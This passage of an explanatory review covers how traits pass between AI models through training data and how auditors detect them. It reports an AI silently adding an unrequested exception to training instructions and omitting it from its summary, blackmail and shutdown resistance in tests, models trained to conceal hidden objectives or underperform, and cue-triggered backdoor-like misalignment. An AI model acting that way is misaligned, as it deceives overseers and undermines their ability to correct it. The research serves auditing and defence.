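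Resistance to reversal is the least explored of these tests. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work on "alignment elasticity", the tendency of models to drift back towards their pretraining behaviour when trained further. This would be a reason to teach good behaviour early. However, the team's aligned documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that training on insecure code can cause.

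A direct comparison would start with two models that score equally well, one trained on documents and the other on demonstrations. Researchers would train both on the same misaligned examples and count how many it takes to double each model's rate of misbehaviour. They could then train both on neutral text to see whether either returns to its earlier behaviour. If the documents had changed the prior more deeply, the model trained on them should be harder to corrupt and quicker to recover. Current evidence supports a real change in the prior on subjects close to that of the documents, but the evidence for a change on other subjects is much weaker.

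### When the writer's values enter the documents

The model that writes the documents can also change what they teach. In *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, Lundqvist (2026) describes trying to use Claude Opus 5.5 to make another model strongly corrigible, meaning willing to accept human correction. Lundqvist asked for documents that would make corrigibility believable "even in extreme cases". In its instructions for generating them, Claude added an exception that let a model refuse to make a change itself if it found the change abhorrent. Lundqvist had not asked for this exception, and Claude left it out of its summary of the instructions.

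The same method taught the trained model other unintuitive beliefs, but the model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it read. Lundqvist's best guess is that the exception came from a similar idea of conscientious objection in Claude's constitution. This is a single anecdote, and only repeating the experiment without the exception could show whether it caused the failure. Unlike subliminal learning, this form of inheritance is visible to anyone who reads the full instructions.

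### Whether today's choices will persist

Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour companies choose for current models will strongly influence much more capable ones. Powerful AIs that work for long periods could therefore follow rules written for weaker chatbots. The essay describes several ways this could happen, most of which have little to do with a model's weights.

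Training data is the most direct way for traits to pass from old models to new ones. Companies train new models on successful reasoning from old ones, and on what people write online about "Claude" or "ChatGPT". One objection is that companies select this reasoning because it solves problems, while the examples chosen to teach values are few, well tracked and easy to replace. Forethought replies that traits can survive filtering, as the experiments on hereditary traits and subliminal learning also suggest. It accepts that companies could probably remove a clearly defined behaviour by training against it, but expects abstract attitudes and goals to be harder to change.

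Companies may also be reluctant to rewrite their specifications. A major change needs agreement from legal, technical and executive staff, and it replaces rules already tried in billions of conversations with something less familiar. If AI systems began improving their successors within weeks, companies might keep the old specification because they had more urgent decisions to make. AI could help them rewrite it, but success is harder to define for a specification than for a capability benchmark. If they suspected the AI of being misaligned, they would also have good reason not to let it edit its successor's values.

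Users and outside developers add to the inertia. OpenAI found it hard to withdraw GPT-4o because people were attached to its manner, and some software relies on models refusing certain requests. But this inertia comes only from existing uses, and the most important uses may not exist yet. Public expectations could be a more welcome constraint, because people who are used to politically impartial models are more likely to notice and oppose one that favours its maker or the government.

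The experiments give the data argument limited support. In Roe and colleagues' work, planted traits usually persisted or faded under plain self-training, and OpenAI's documents had little lasting effect outside questions like those they were based on. Once Anthropic noticed that Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in tests, it trained the behaviour out, and Claude Opus 4.5 no longer showed it in those tests. These results fit Forethought's concession about clearly defined behaviours. The data argument is more convincing for attitudes that nobody measures and specifications that nobody finds time to revise.

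Forethought recommends that companies prepare alternative specifications, training data and tests before they need them. The most contentious alternative it suggests is a less corrigible model, for a future in which AIs might do better by acting on their own judgement than by carrying out human intentions. It also advises particular care when models take on a new role and nobody has settled how they should behave, such as how an AI agent should treat people other than its user. When Claude ran a vending machine, it might give an overly generous deal to a customer who asked nicely or drive an extremely hard bargain.

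## Checking model-written data before training on it

A developer can check a data set for unwanted traits before training on it, rather than finding them in the finished model or after its release. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a data set of business skills that made the model less honest. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, the data had looked ordinary, and the effect was discovered only after deployment.

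### Filters, AI judges and human readers

Keyword filters and AI judges are the easiest checks to run. A filter removes examples that contain listed words, and a judge reads each example and decides whether it hints at a trait. Both rely on visible signs in the text, which is why language models couldn't reliably detect the trait in Cloud and colleagues' subliminal data.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a keyword filter and GPT-4o on four data sets designed to make a model favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the UK. Neither flagged anything. This is weak evidence against these checks, because the researchers had already used people and language models to remove suspicious examples, so few were left for similar checks to catch.

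Even people who can read a whole data set struggle to predict how training on it will change a model. In a test from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 21 machine learning researchers read sets of about 150 examples and picked which of eight behaviours each set would induce. They were right 63% of the time. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most sets induced several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 scored 86%, but it often answered that the model would resist being shut down, a behaviour that two-thirds of the sets induced. On the stricter measure of naming the one behaviour each set was meant to induce, GPT-5.6 scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

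Three versions of GPT-5.6, used as auditors, all missed the intended behaviour in 20% of the full collection of 6,575 data sets. One of these sets contained everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies. The researchers had searched for data sets that are hard to predict, so auditors might miss much less in ordinary data. The sets that all three auditors missed also affected other models less consistently. When the researchers trained five other models, 53% of these sets affected every model, compared with 84% of the sets the auditors predicted correctly.

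### Signals that no single example carries

Checking examples one at a time can't catch a signal that exists only in the collection. Zershaaneh Qureshi, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, describes a case in a 2026 interview with Owain Evans, who worked on the original subliminal learning paper. Researchers trained a model on harmless facts about a person, such as a favourite soup or composer. The facts all matched Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him. Many people share any one of those preferences, so no single fact would be grounds for filtering it out. Qureshi says the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit, although someone who read all the facts together might have recognised Hitler.

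A single list of numbers may give little sign of the teacher model's preferences. Suppose one number appears in 1% of an ordinary teacher's lists and 1.5% of an owl-loving teacher's. A list containing that number is only 1.5 times as likely to come from the owl-loving teacher, so no sensible filter would remove it. But in 10,000 lists, the number should appear in about 100 from the ordinary teacher and 150 from the owl-loving one. Chance usually shifts such a count by only about 10, so the excess is obvious. Even if you checked a thousand numbers, chance would rarely push any of them that far.

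Counting how often each number appears can show that a teacher model is unusual, but only by comparison with lists from an ordinary teacher. It doesn't show what is unusual about the teacher. An excess of one number, for example, doesn't indicate that the teacher favors owls.

The signal can also lie in which examples someone kept. Aden-Ali and colleagues used a trait prompt to choose preference pairs, a method called logit-linear selection. Every pair is genuine, so a reader would have to compare the selected pairs with the rejected ones to notice the signal.

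### Recovering the prompt behind the data

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, by Hu, Koyejo and Potts, describes SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), a method that attempts the harder task of naming the trait. SALVE looks for the system prompt that best explains a data set, and the developer doesn't have to suspect a particular trait beforehand.

The method relies on the fact that text written under one system prompt is, on average, more probable under that prompt than under any other. If s* is the teacher's prompt and s is a candidate, the average loss (negative log-probability) of the data under s is

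loss(s) = entropy of the teacher's responses + KL(responses under s* ‖ responses under s).

The entropy is the same for every candidate. The KL divergence can't be negative and is zero when the candidate s is the teacher's prompt, so no other candidate has a lower loss. Suppose an owl prompt makes the next number 347 with 60% probability and 348 with 40%, while a cat prompt reverses these probabilities. On the owl teacher's lists, the average loss is 0.67 under the owl prompt and 0.75 under the cat prompt.

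Hu and colleagues also prove that, with probability 1, no other prompt ties with the best one. This holds if the model's starting weights came from a continuous distribution and its training took a finite number of gradient steps. The proof assumes unlimited data, sampled at a temperature of 1 from the full distribution of the same model, with no filtering. Their experiments instead used 10,000 examples per data set, sampling settings that cut off improbable tokens, and a format filter. The theorem also covers only the best prompt, so a prompt that fits nearly as well could look quite different from it.

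Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE searches in four steps:

1. It puts a "soft prompt" in place of the system prompt. This consists of 128 adjustable vectors, each the size of a token's internal representation. Training adjusts the vectors to make the data more probable and leaves the model's weights alone.
2. It asks the model to repeat its system prompt. The model often describes the soft prompt in ordinary language, but sometimes falls back on a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant".
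3. It therefore samples 64 possible opening sentences, tries each one as the system prompt, and measures how well it predicts 256 of the training examples. It keeps the best four.
4. It samples 16 continuations of each, one sentence long, and again keeps the best four. This is a beam search. After up to 12 rounds, SALVE returns the best-fitting prompt it has seen.

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B teachers with a strong preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs per animal. They compared it with LARGO and seven other text optimisers. Like SALVE, LARGO asks the model to describe a soft prompt, but it uses each description as the starting point for a new soft prompt. The table includes GBDA, which fit best of those seven, and OPRO, which has GPT-5.4-mini propose prompts after seeing examples and earlier scores.

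| Prompt | Average loss on unseen lists | Runs that named the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own prompt | 0.410 | – |
| Qwen's default prompt | 0.516 | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 |
| LARGO | 0.445 | 17 of 20 |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 |

None of the other five named the animal either. One of SALVE's prompts described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The original model named the right animal 88% of the time when given SALVE's prompts, compared with 5% under the default prompt.

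GBDA's prompts were gibberish, yet they closed about 60% of the gap in loss between the default prompt and the teacher's, compared with about 75% for SALVE. A prompt can therefore fit well without revealing the trait. Having the model put the soft prompt into words seems to be what reveals it. The beam search matters less here, since sampling many complete descriptions and keeping the best also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

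The other optimisers can still be useful. In all five runs, OPRO recovered the teacher's instruction to use only the digits 6 and 7, a pattern anyone can see in the data.

### Traits that students failed to learn

SALVE also found preferences in data that barely affected the students trained on it. When Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 3 and two Llama models, the Llama students hardly changed, but SALVE still reliably identified the animal. The preference was evidently in the data, although ordinary LoRA training had not passed it on to the students.

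The researchers tested this explanation by making the students' training more like learning a new system prompt. In one version, they added 16 random tokens or a string of emojis to the student's system prompt during training and testing. In another, they trained only the table that turns tokens into vectors. Both changes strengthened subliminal learning, and the Llama students began to show the teacher's preference.

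This makes a positive result harder to interpret. SALVE's warning about the Llama data would have been a false alarm for a developer using the ordinary recipe, but correct after a seemingly minor change to that recipe. So if an earlier student trained on a data set showed no problems, that is weak evidence that the data set is safe.

### Hidden prompts in preference data

Number lists are an artificial test, so Hu and colleagues also applied SALVE to preference data. They used logit-linear selection to choose 25,000 of 740,000 pairs from a public data set, once with a prompt for extreme sycophancy and once with a prompt for an evil AI. A small OLMo model scored the pairs. SALVE then searched for prompts that minimised the DPO loss, using that model and four unrelated ones.

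To grade the recovered prompts, Claude Sonnet 5 read each one and made five predictions about how training would change a model. A separate call to Claude judged whether any prediction matched the planted trait. On average, the predictions matched 62% of the time for sycophancy and 74% for misalignment. For randomly chosen pairs, they matched sycophancy about 3% of the time and never matched misalignment.

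One prompt that SALVE recovered from the sycophancy data included "agree with every single thing I say". But 5 of the 15 runs on that data scored 10% or less, and one of them produced instructions for sarcasm and cat pictures. A developer would need to run SALVE several times and expect some of the results to be misleading.

### Reading a data set through the model's activations

Another approach takes less compute because it skips the search for a prompt and instead measures the model's activations as it reads the data. Developers can do this with persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is the model's average activation on responses that show a trait minus its average activation on responses that don't. To screen a data set, a developer measures how far the model's activations on the data set's responses project onto the vector, compared with its activations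 on its own responses to the same prompts.

A control experiment in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the idea that these vectors represent particular traits. Adding persona vectors to OLMo 3's activations changed its behaviour 3 to 10 times as much as adding random vectors or vectors calculated from shuffled labels. But a vector that steers a model well in this way may still be poor at spotting faint signals in data.

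Wang and colleagues let the data supply the vector. They averaged the model's activation at the last token of each training example and added a multiple of this average while the model answered test questions:

new activation = old activation + α × average activation on the data.

No training takes place. If the model now names pandas more often as its favourite animal, the method predicts that training would have a similar effect. The table gives results for Qwen3-14B:

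| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method correctly predicted the direction of change in three of four cases, but the size of its predictions is a poor guide to risk. It predicted rises of 12.4 percentage points for pandas and 12.6 for Reagan, but the actual rises after training were 16.6 and 89 points. The New York error may have little to do with the hidden bias, since training on ordinary data also cut that answer to 0.8%.

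These results probably overstate how well the method works. Wang and colleagues tried a range of values for α and reported the best result, but a developer would have to choose α without knowing the answer. They also counted shifts below a threshold as no change, and the threshold varied between models and tasks, so the rate of false alarms on ordinary data is unclear. The method is fast, taking about 450 seconds for Qwen3-14B compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for training. But like a persona vector, it can only test for preferences that somebody thinks to ask about.

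Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for traits without choosing them in advance. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, each active on a small share of texts. A statistical test then finds features that differ between the preferred and rejected responses in a preference data set, and a developer reviews the list before training. In Dolci, a widely used public data set, these features suggested that training would weaken safeguards and increase sycophancy. A model trained on Dolci was indeed easier to jailbreak (talk out of its safety rules) than it had been after SFT.

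The researchers also planted traits in 5% of the training data and tried four ways of stopping a Llama model from learning them. They removed the tokens that expressed the trait, subtracted the trait's score from the reward, steered the model towards the trait during training, or added a prompt asking for the trait during training and dropped it afterwards. With the last two methods, the model's weights need to change less because the steering or prompt already produces the trait. Removing tokens was less reliable for diffuse traits, as the failure of item-by-item filters would suggest.

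### Obstacles in real training data

SALVE and the activation methods need access to a model's internals. For number lists, that model should be the one that wrote them. Nobody has that access for web pages written by unknown chatbots, but this matters less because arbitrary signals like those in number lists rarely pass between unrelated models. When traits pass between unrelated models, as with selected preference pairs, SALVE can work with an unrelated model too.

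A more serious problem is that accidental traits usually come from a teacher's weights, so there may be no prompt to recover. Hu and colleagues tested a similar case by using learned steering vectors to give teachers their preferences. SALVE's chosen prompt named the preferred animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, its candidates included a prompt that named the animal, but a different one fitted the data better. Many dispositions may be too complex for any short prompt to describe. The standard procedure for extracting persona vectors also fails for some traits, according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), although a vector borrowed from a related fine-tuned model sometimes works.

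Real data sets also mix many sources. When Hu and colleagues diluted the biased number lists with unrelated ones, SALVE began to miss the animal at about the point where students stopped learning the preference. That is reassuring when the data carries a single trait, but if it carries several, one prompt may capture only the most prominent. Wang and colleagues left mixed data to future work.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. A SALVE run on 10,000 short examples took about 1.5 GPU-hours with a 7-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for R1. Splitting a set of that size into batches of 10,000 and running SALVE four times on each would take about 480 GPU-hours. Longer examples and a larger model would multiply this, but a company that can train such a model could probably afford it.

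False alarms may waste more than computing time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 batches contain hidden sycophancy, and SALVE performs as it did on the preference data. It would correctly flag about 6 of the 10 and wrongly flag about 33 of the others, so only about one alarm in six would be real. In practice, the developer wouldn't know to look for sycophancy, and the auditor makes five predictions about every batch, whether or not anything is wrong. When one run on random data produced an empty prompt, the auditor still predicted sycophancy 4 times out of 10.

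Even a perfect reading of the data wouldn't show what training on it will do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which LoRA training on insecure code activated a misaligned persona in a 32-billion-parameter model, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. Checking one batch from a teacher also doesn't show that later batches are safe. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the number lists affected subliminal learning much more than the seed used for training.

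Training several trial students gives more direct evidence. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tune copies of one model on different tasks written by the same teacher, then look for a change in the weights that is nearly the same in every copy. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should produce this shared change, whereas the changes from learning each task should differ. A developer doesn't have to guess the trait in advance, but has to train all the copies before learning anything.

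## Tracing a trained model's disposition to its source

Checks on training data come too late for a model that is already trained. An auditor has to work backwards from the model's behaviour, first finding the disposition and then looking for the training stage, examples or teacher that produced it. The disposition may appear only in situations like those where the model learned it. Deleting any single example may make no difference, as with Gemini's doubts about the date. An outside auditor also often lacks both the training data and the parent model, the checkpoint from which training started.

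### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Evans, Betley and others reported emergent misalignment in 2025 in models trained on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of correcting it. They mixed the bad examples with good ones, trained on good examples afterwards, or reworded the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seemed acceptable. With all three methods, models looked aligned on ordinary questions but still misbehaved when a question resembled the training data.

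In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", and 8.7% were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

The results for insecure code follow the same pattern:

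| Training | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code that users requested for teaching | Question framed as class material | Near zero | 7.1% |

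Training on harmless chats afterwards worked best, leaving a remainder of only 0.41%. Mixing those chats into the training data worked much worse. Even a model trained on 90% insecure code looked fine until someone asked it for a Python string.

Inoculation prompting is a form of the rewording method that adds a system prompt during training to account for the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tried it on the harmless facts that made a model identify as Hitler. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the training data's unusual format. After training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most models rarely or never did so. But when the researchers put that prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often made the models claim to be Hitler again.

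Training a model on its own text led to fewer misaligned answers in some cases. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt. When they restored that prompt after training, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time if it had written the trivia answers itself, and 21.6% of the time if Qwen had written them. Self-written data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

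An audit can miss even an ordinary cue. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of its answers to questions about the sea and in no other answers. An auditor who asks 1,000 varied questions, ten of them about the sea, has a 60% chance of seeing no misbehavior.

### What blind audits find

In a blind audit, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic ran one in 2025. They gave a model a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, and trained it to conceal that objective. Three of four teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). In another audit, the models' answers alone weren't enough to identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

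Human auditors can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They used either demonstrations or synthetic documents to instil each behaviour, then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models.

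The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned each model, sometimes with an additional tool, and submitted ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary prompting, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the audited model continued them as plain text outside the chat format.

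How a model acquired its behaviour mattered as much as the auditing tool. Across all tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger kind. On those models, no tool beat ordinary prompting by more than 2.1 percentage points. This is discouraging for auditing inherited traits, because a student usually learns from its teacher's responses, which are demonstrations.

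Having a model write the *user's* next message instead of its own can help an auditor find a cue without guessing it. Ordinary prompting rarely uncovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. With this method, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Following up on that detail exposed the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, at least for models with the weaker concealment training.

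Tools can also mislead. Steering models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because the models often claimed to have misalignment they didn't have. In other cases the auditor misread good evidence. For example, summaries of one model's conversations directly described its growing enthusiasm, but the auditor called it sycophancy.

*How to train your model organism* (2026), which describes audits of models with planted biases in a clinical setting, also finds that a tool's usefulness depends on the trait. All three tools that read or changed the models' activations helped to uncover racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find. Among the models with a gender bias, those that had kept more of the original model's chat quality revealed less about the bias. Careful training may therefore make a model harder to audit.

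A stronger auditor might succeed more often than these rates suggest. Success might be less common with real dispositions, because ten guesses is a generous allowance and a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose gradually from varied data. No audit described here tested whether a model had deliberately shaped its successor, a risk that Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) include in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*.

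### Comparing a model with its parent

If an auditor has the parent model, the simplest way to look for what changed is to compare its answers with the trained model's. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compares base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo to locate the source of Gemma's frustrated outbursts. The base models were broadly similar. From neutral starting points, 6% of the Gemma chat version's continuations were highly frustrated, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the Qwen and OLMo chat versions. Post-training therefore amplified the trait in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Google DeepMind's post-training diffing can narrow the search further by swapping the base model, prompts or teacher.

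Model diffing usually means comparing what happens inside the two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran each model and its parent on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. They took the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens and calculated

difference at token j = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before).

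They then translated this difference into words the model associates with it. They also steered the model by adding the difference to its activations as it generated text. For a student that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the words included "cat" and "kitty". When the steered student was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included "a cozy cat coffee".

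The researchers gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned on. With five questions to each model and its parent, it identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 questions but no activation differences did so for 39%. The method also identified the love of cats without any questions to the student, although this was the only subliminal case they tested.

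The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can reduce its loss by making words about cake slightly more likely everywhere, even at the start of an unrelated text. When Minder and colleagues removed the difference from the activations, the models predicted their fine-tuning data less well.

Varied data removes most of this advantage. The researchers taught some models false facts with 40,000 synthetic documents. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts weakened the traces considerably, and adding 40,000 left the agent unable to name the subject reliably. Ordinary chat training left few traces or none. The 91% figure is therefore a poor guide to commercial models, which train on many subjects at once.

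Mixing in ordinary data can thus weaken two kinds of audit, since it also kept the standard questions from revealing emergent misalignment. No experiment here tested both effects on the same model, but a disposition that appears only with a cue may change activations very little on random web text, so diffing could miss it too. In his interview with Qureshi, Evans has a similar doubt about activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. He thinks they might detect a malicious backdoor while it is active, but is less optimistic that they could find an inactive one or its trigger. The oracles also sometimes produce made-up explanations.

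### Influence functions

Once auditors know what the disposition is, they can look for the training examples behind it. The direct test is to delete an example, retrain the model and measure the change, which *STRIDE* (2026) calls the leave-one-out effect. Testing every example in a data set of 800,000 would take 800,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained model. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes them as estimating what would happen if one example counted very slightly more in training.

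For a training example z and a measure of behaviour φ, the formula is

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z, the direction of weight change that raises that loss fastest. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. −H⁻¹∇L(z) approximates how the weights would move if z counted more in training. Multiplying by ∇φ converts this movement into a change in behaviour.

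For example, a model might have a single weight, its predicted rating, and learn from ten ratings that average 5, one of which is 10. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient on the rating of 10 is 5 − 10 = −5, so that rating's influence on the prediction is 5. Deleting it removes a tenth of the data, so the formula gives a fall of 0.5 in the prediction, from 5 to 4.5. Retraining on the other nine ratings gives 4.44.

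The approximation is less secure for a language model. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and the Hessian is far too large to calculate exactly. A worse problem is the redundancy that let Gemini's traits survive deletion. Suppose a habit starts with log-odds of −4, and each of three batches of data adds 4. The model then shows the habit

- 99.97% of the time with all three batches;
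- 98.2% with two;
- 50% with one;
- 1.8% with none.

The formula attributes only 0.13 percentage points of the habit's rate to each batch. Together, the three scores predict that deleting all three batches would lower the rate by 0.4 points, but it actually falls by 98. Scoring log-odds instead would fix this example, because the batches' contributions add up on that scale, but it wouldn't fix cases where examples change one another's effect. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that ranking examples by separate scores ignores such interactions, and *Simfluence* (2023) cites earlier work in which influence scores systematically underestimated the effect of groups. *STRIDE* measures many subsets instead of scoring each example directly, but it assumes that a small fraction of the examples carry most of the influence. That assumption held in its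 own tests but looks doubtful for a trait like Gemini's.

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested influence scores on emergent misalignment. They trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then scored the examples, deleted some and retrained, using 12 random seeds for each test. Deleting a random 20% made almost no difference. Deleting the most influential 20% lowered the rate to about 40%, and deleting the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%.

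The scores are therefore informative, but acting on them removed little of the trait. This is because many small subsets of the data are each enough to produce it, so no short list of examples is responsible. In another test, a random 5% of the data, about 295 examples, produced at least as much misalignment as the full set. Paulo and colleagues also couldn't say what made some examples worse. Overconfident and clearly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than using the scores.

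Scores from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad car advice and sometimes negative for the other subjects. An auditor who substitutes an open model for the model being audited could therefore blame the wrong examples.

Influence scores can also favour superficial matches. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) looked for the training data behind a model's violent answer to a question about revenge. Ordinary influence functions ranked data about legal terms, tax relief and food highest. When they replaced the single answer in the formula with the model's activation along a persona vector for "evil", the top results concerned oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. This version also removed misalignment more effectively in their filtering tests.

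A much simpler method measures only how far each example's activations point along the vector. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. At those speeds, a set the size of DeepSeek's, with 800,000 examples, would take about 13 hours instead of 11 days. But the simpler method sometimes failed completely when the training data looked unlike the trait, for example when a model became "evil" after training on flawed mathematics.

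*MAGIC* (2025) more accurately predicts how one particular model would have turned out with different data. In tests that deleted random 1% subsets of Gemma-2B's instruction data, its predictions correlated 0.97 with the actual losses on test examples, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. But even a perfect method would give redundant examples low scores.

Tracing a disposition back to pretraining is harder still, and finding a plausible source isn't enough to show that it caused the disposition. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that cause misalignment, searched a million web documents for their likely sources, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on synthetic questions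 and answers with the same content did. The stories may still have created the features in pretraining, since training on a story early can have a different effect from fine-tuning on it later.

### Identifying the teacher and the parent

An auditor without the training data can still try to find out which model wrote it, but the trained model's own answer to "Who are you?" is poor evidence. All the AuditBench models were versions of Llama, but a system prompt told them they were "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research". A model can also pick up the wrong name from chatbot answers on the web. The name a model gives is also a weak guide to its traits, since Gemma's student stayed gloomy even when it no longer identified itself as Gemma.

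Later training is less likely to accidentally hide a teacher's influence on sentence structure. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, replace each word in a response with its part-of-speech tag and count sequences of three to five tags. They compare the student's patterns with those of several possible teachers, adjusting for how similar the teachers are to one another. They tested 12 public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, most of which had since undergone reinforcement learning or self-play without more of R1's text. The method traced all 12 to R1, on both mathematics and conversation, and ruled out R1 for two base models that had never learned from it.

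The test on descendants involved only one teacher. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained 19 students on mathematics and 19 on conversation, using text from three teachers. The method identified the correct teacher for 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students. When the researchers left the true teacher out of the candidates, the method never attributed a student to the wrong teacher. But zero errors in 19 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%.

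The exact teacher is much harder to identify when the candidates are closely related, and enough later fine-tuning can hide an earlier teacher. Jang and colleagues therefore warn that a negative result doesn't show that a developer never used a model's text.

Other tests check for shared weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give two models the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. They conclude that one model derives from the other only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspected child agrees with unrelated models. Across more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90% to 95% of the relationships they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of the real ones. The test can miss a parent if the child was heavily fine-tuned, and it can give a false positive when unrelated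 models were trained on similar data.

*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that returns a set of possible relatives instead of a single answer. With two true relatives among 50 candidates, the sets contained 2.1 models on average and achieved 96% coverage.

These tests can help an auditor decide where to look, though they don't identify a disposition. If a student and its suspected teacher share a parent model, a trait could have passed between them even through data that looks meaningless. If they don't, the auditor can concentrate on ordinary text and visible habits.

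### The records an audit needs

Good records would make much of this investigation unnecessary. OpenAI could trace ChatGPT's references to goblins to a reward because it had both the outputs and their scores. Diffing requires the parent model, and influence functions require the training data, so a developer who deletes either can no longer use the corresponding method.

The records also have to identify the right checkpoint. Jang and colleagues tested a rival method that compares a model with an earlier version of itself. On mathematics, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 descendants when the earlier version predated the training on R1's text. It succeeded for only 3 of the 12 when the earlier version came from just after that training, because both versions had then been trained on R1's text.

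The most useful record for tracing a disposition that came from a teacher would list which model wrote each part of the data, the system prompt it was given, and how the developer selected the responses. Public documents are much less specific. An outside auditor with only Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, would have to guess which teachers to test.
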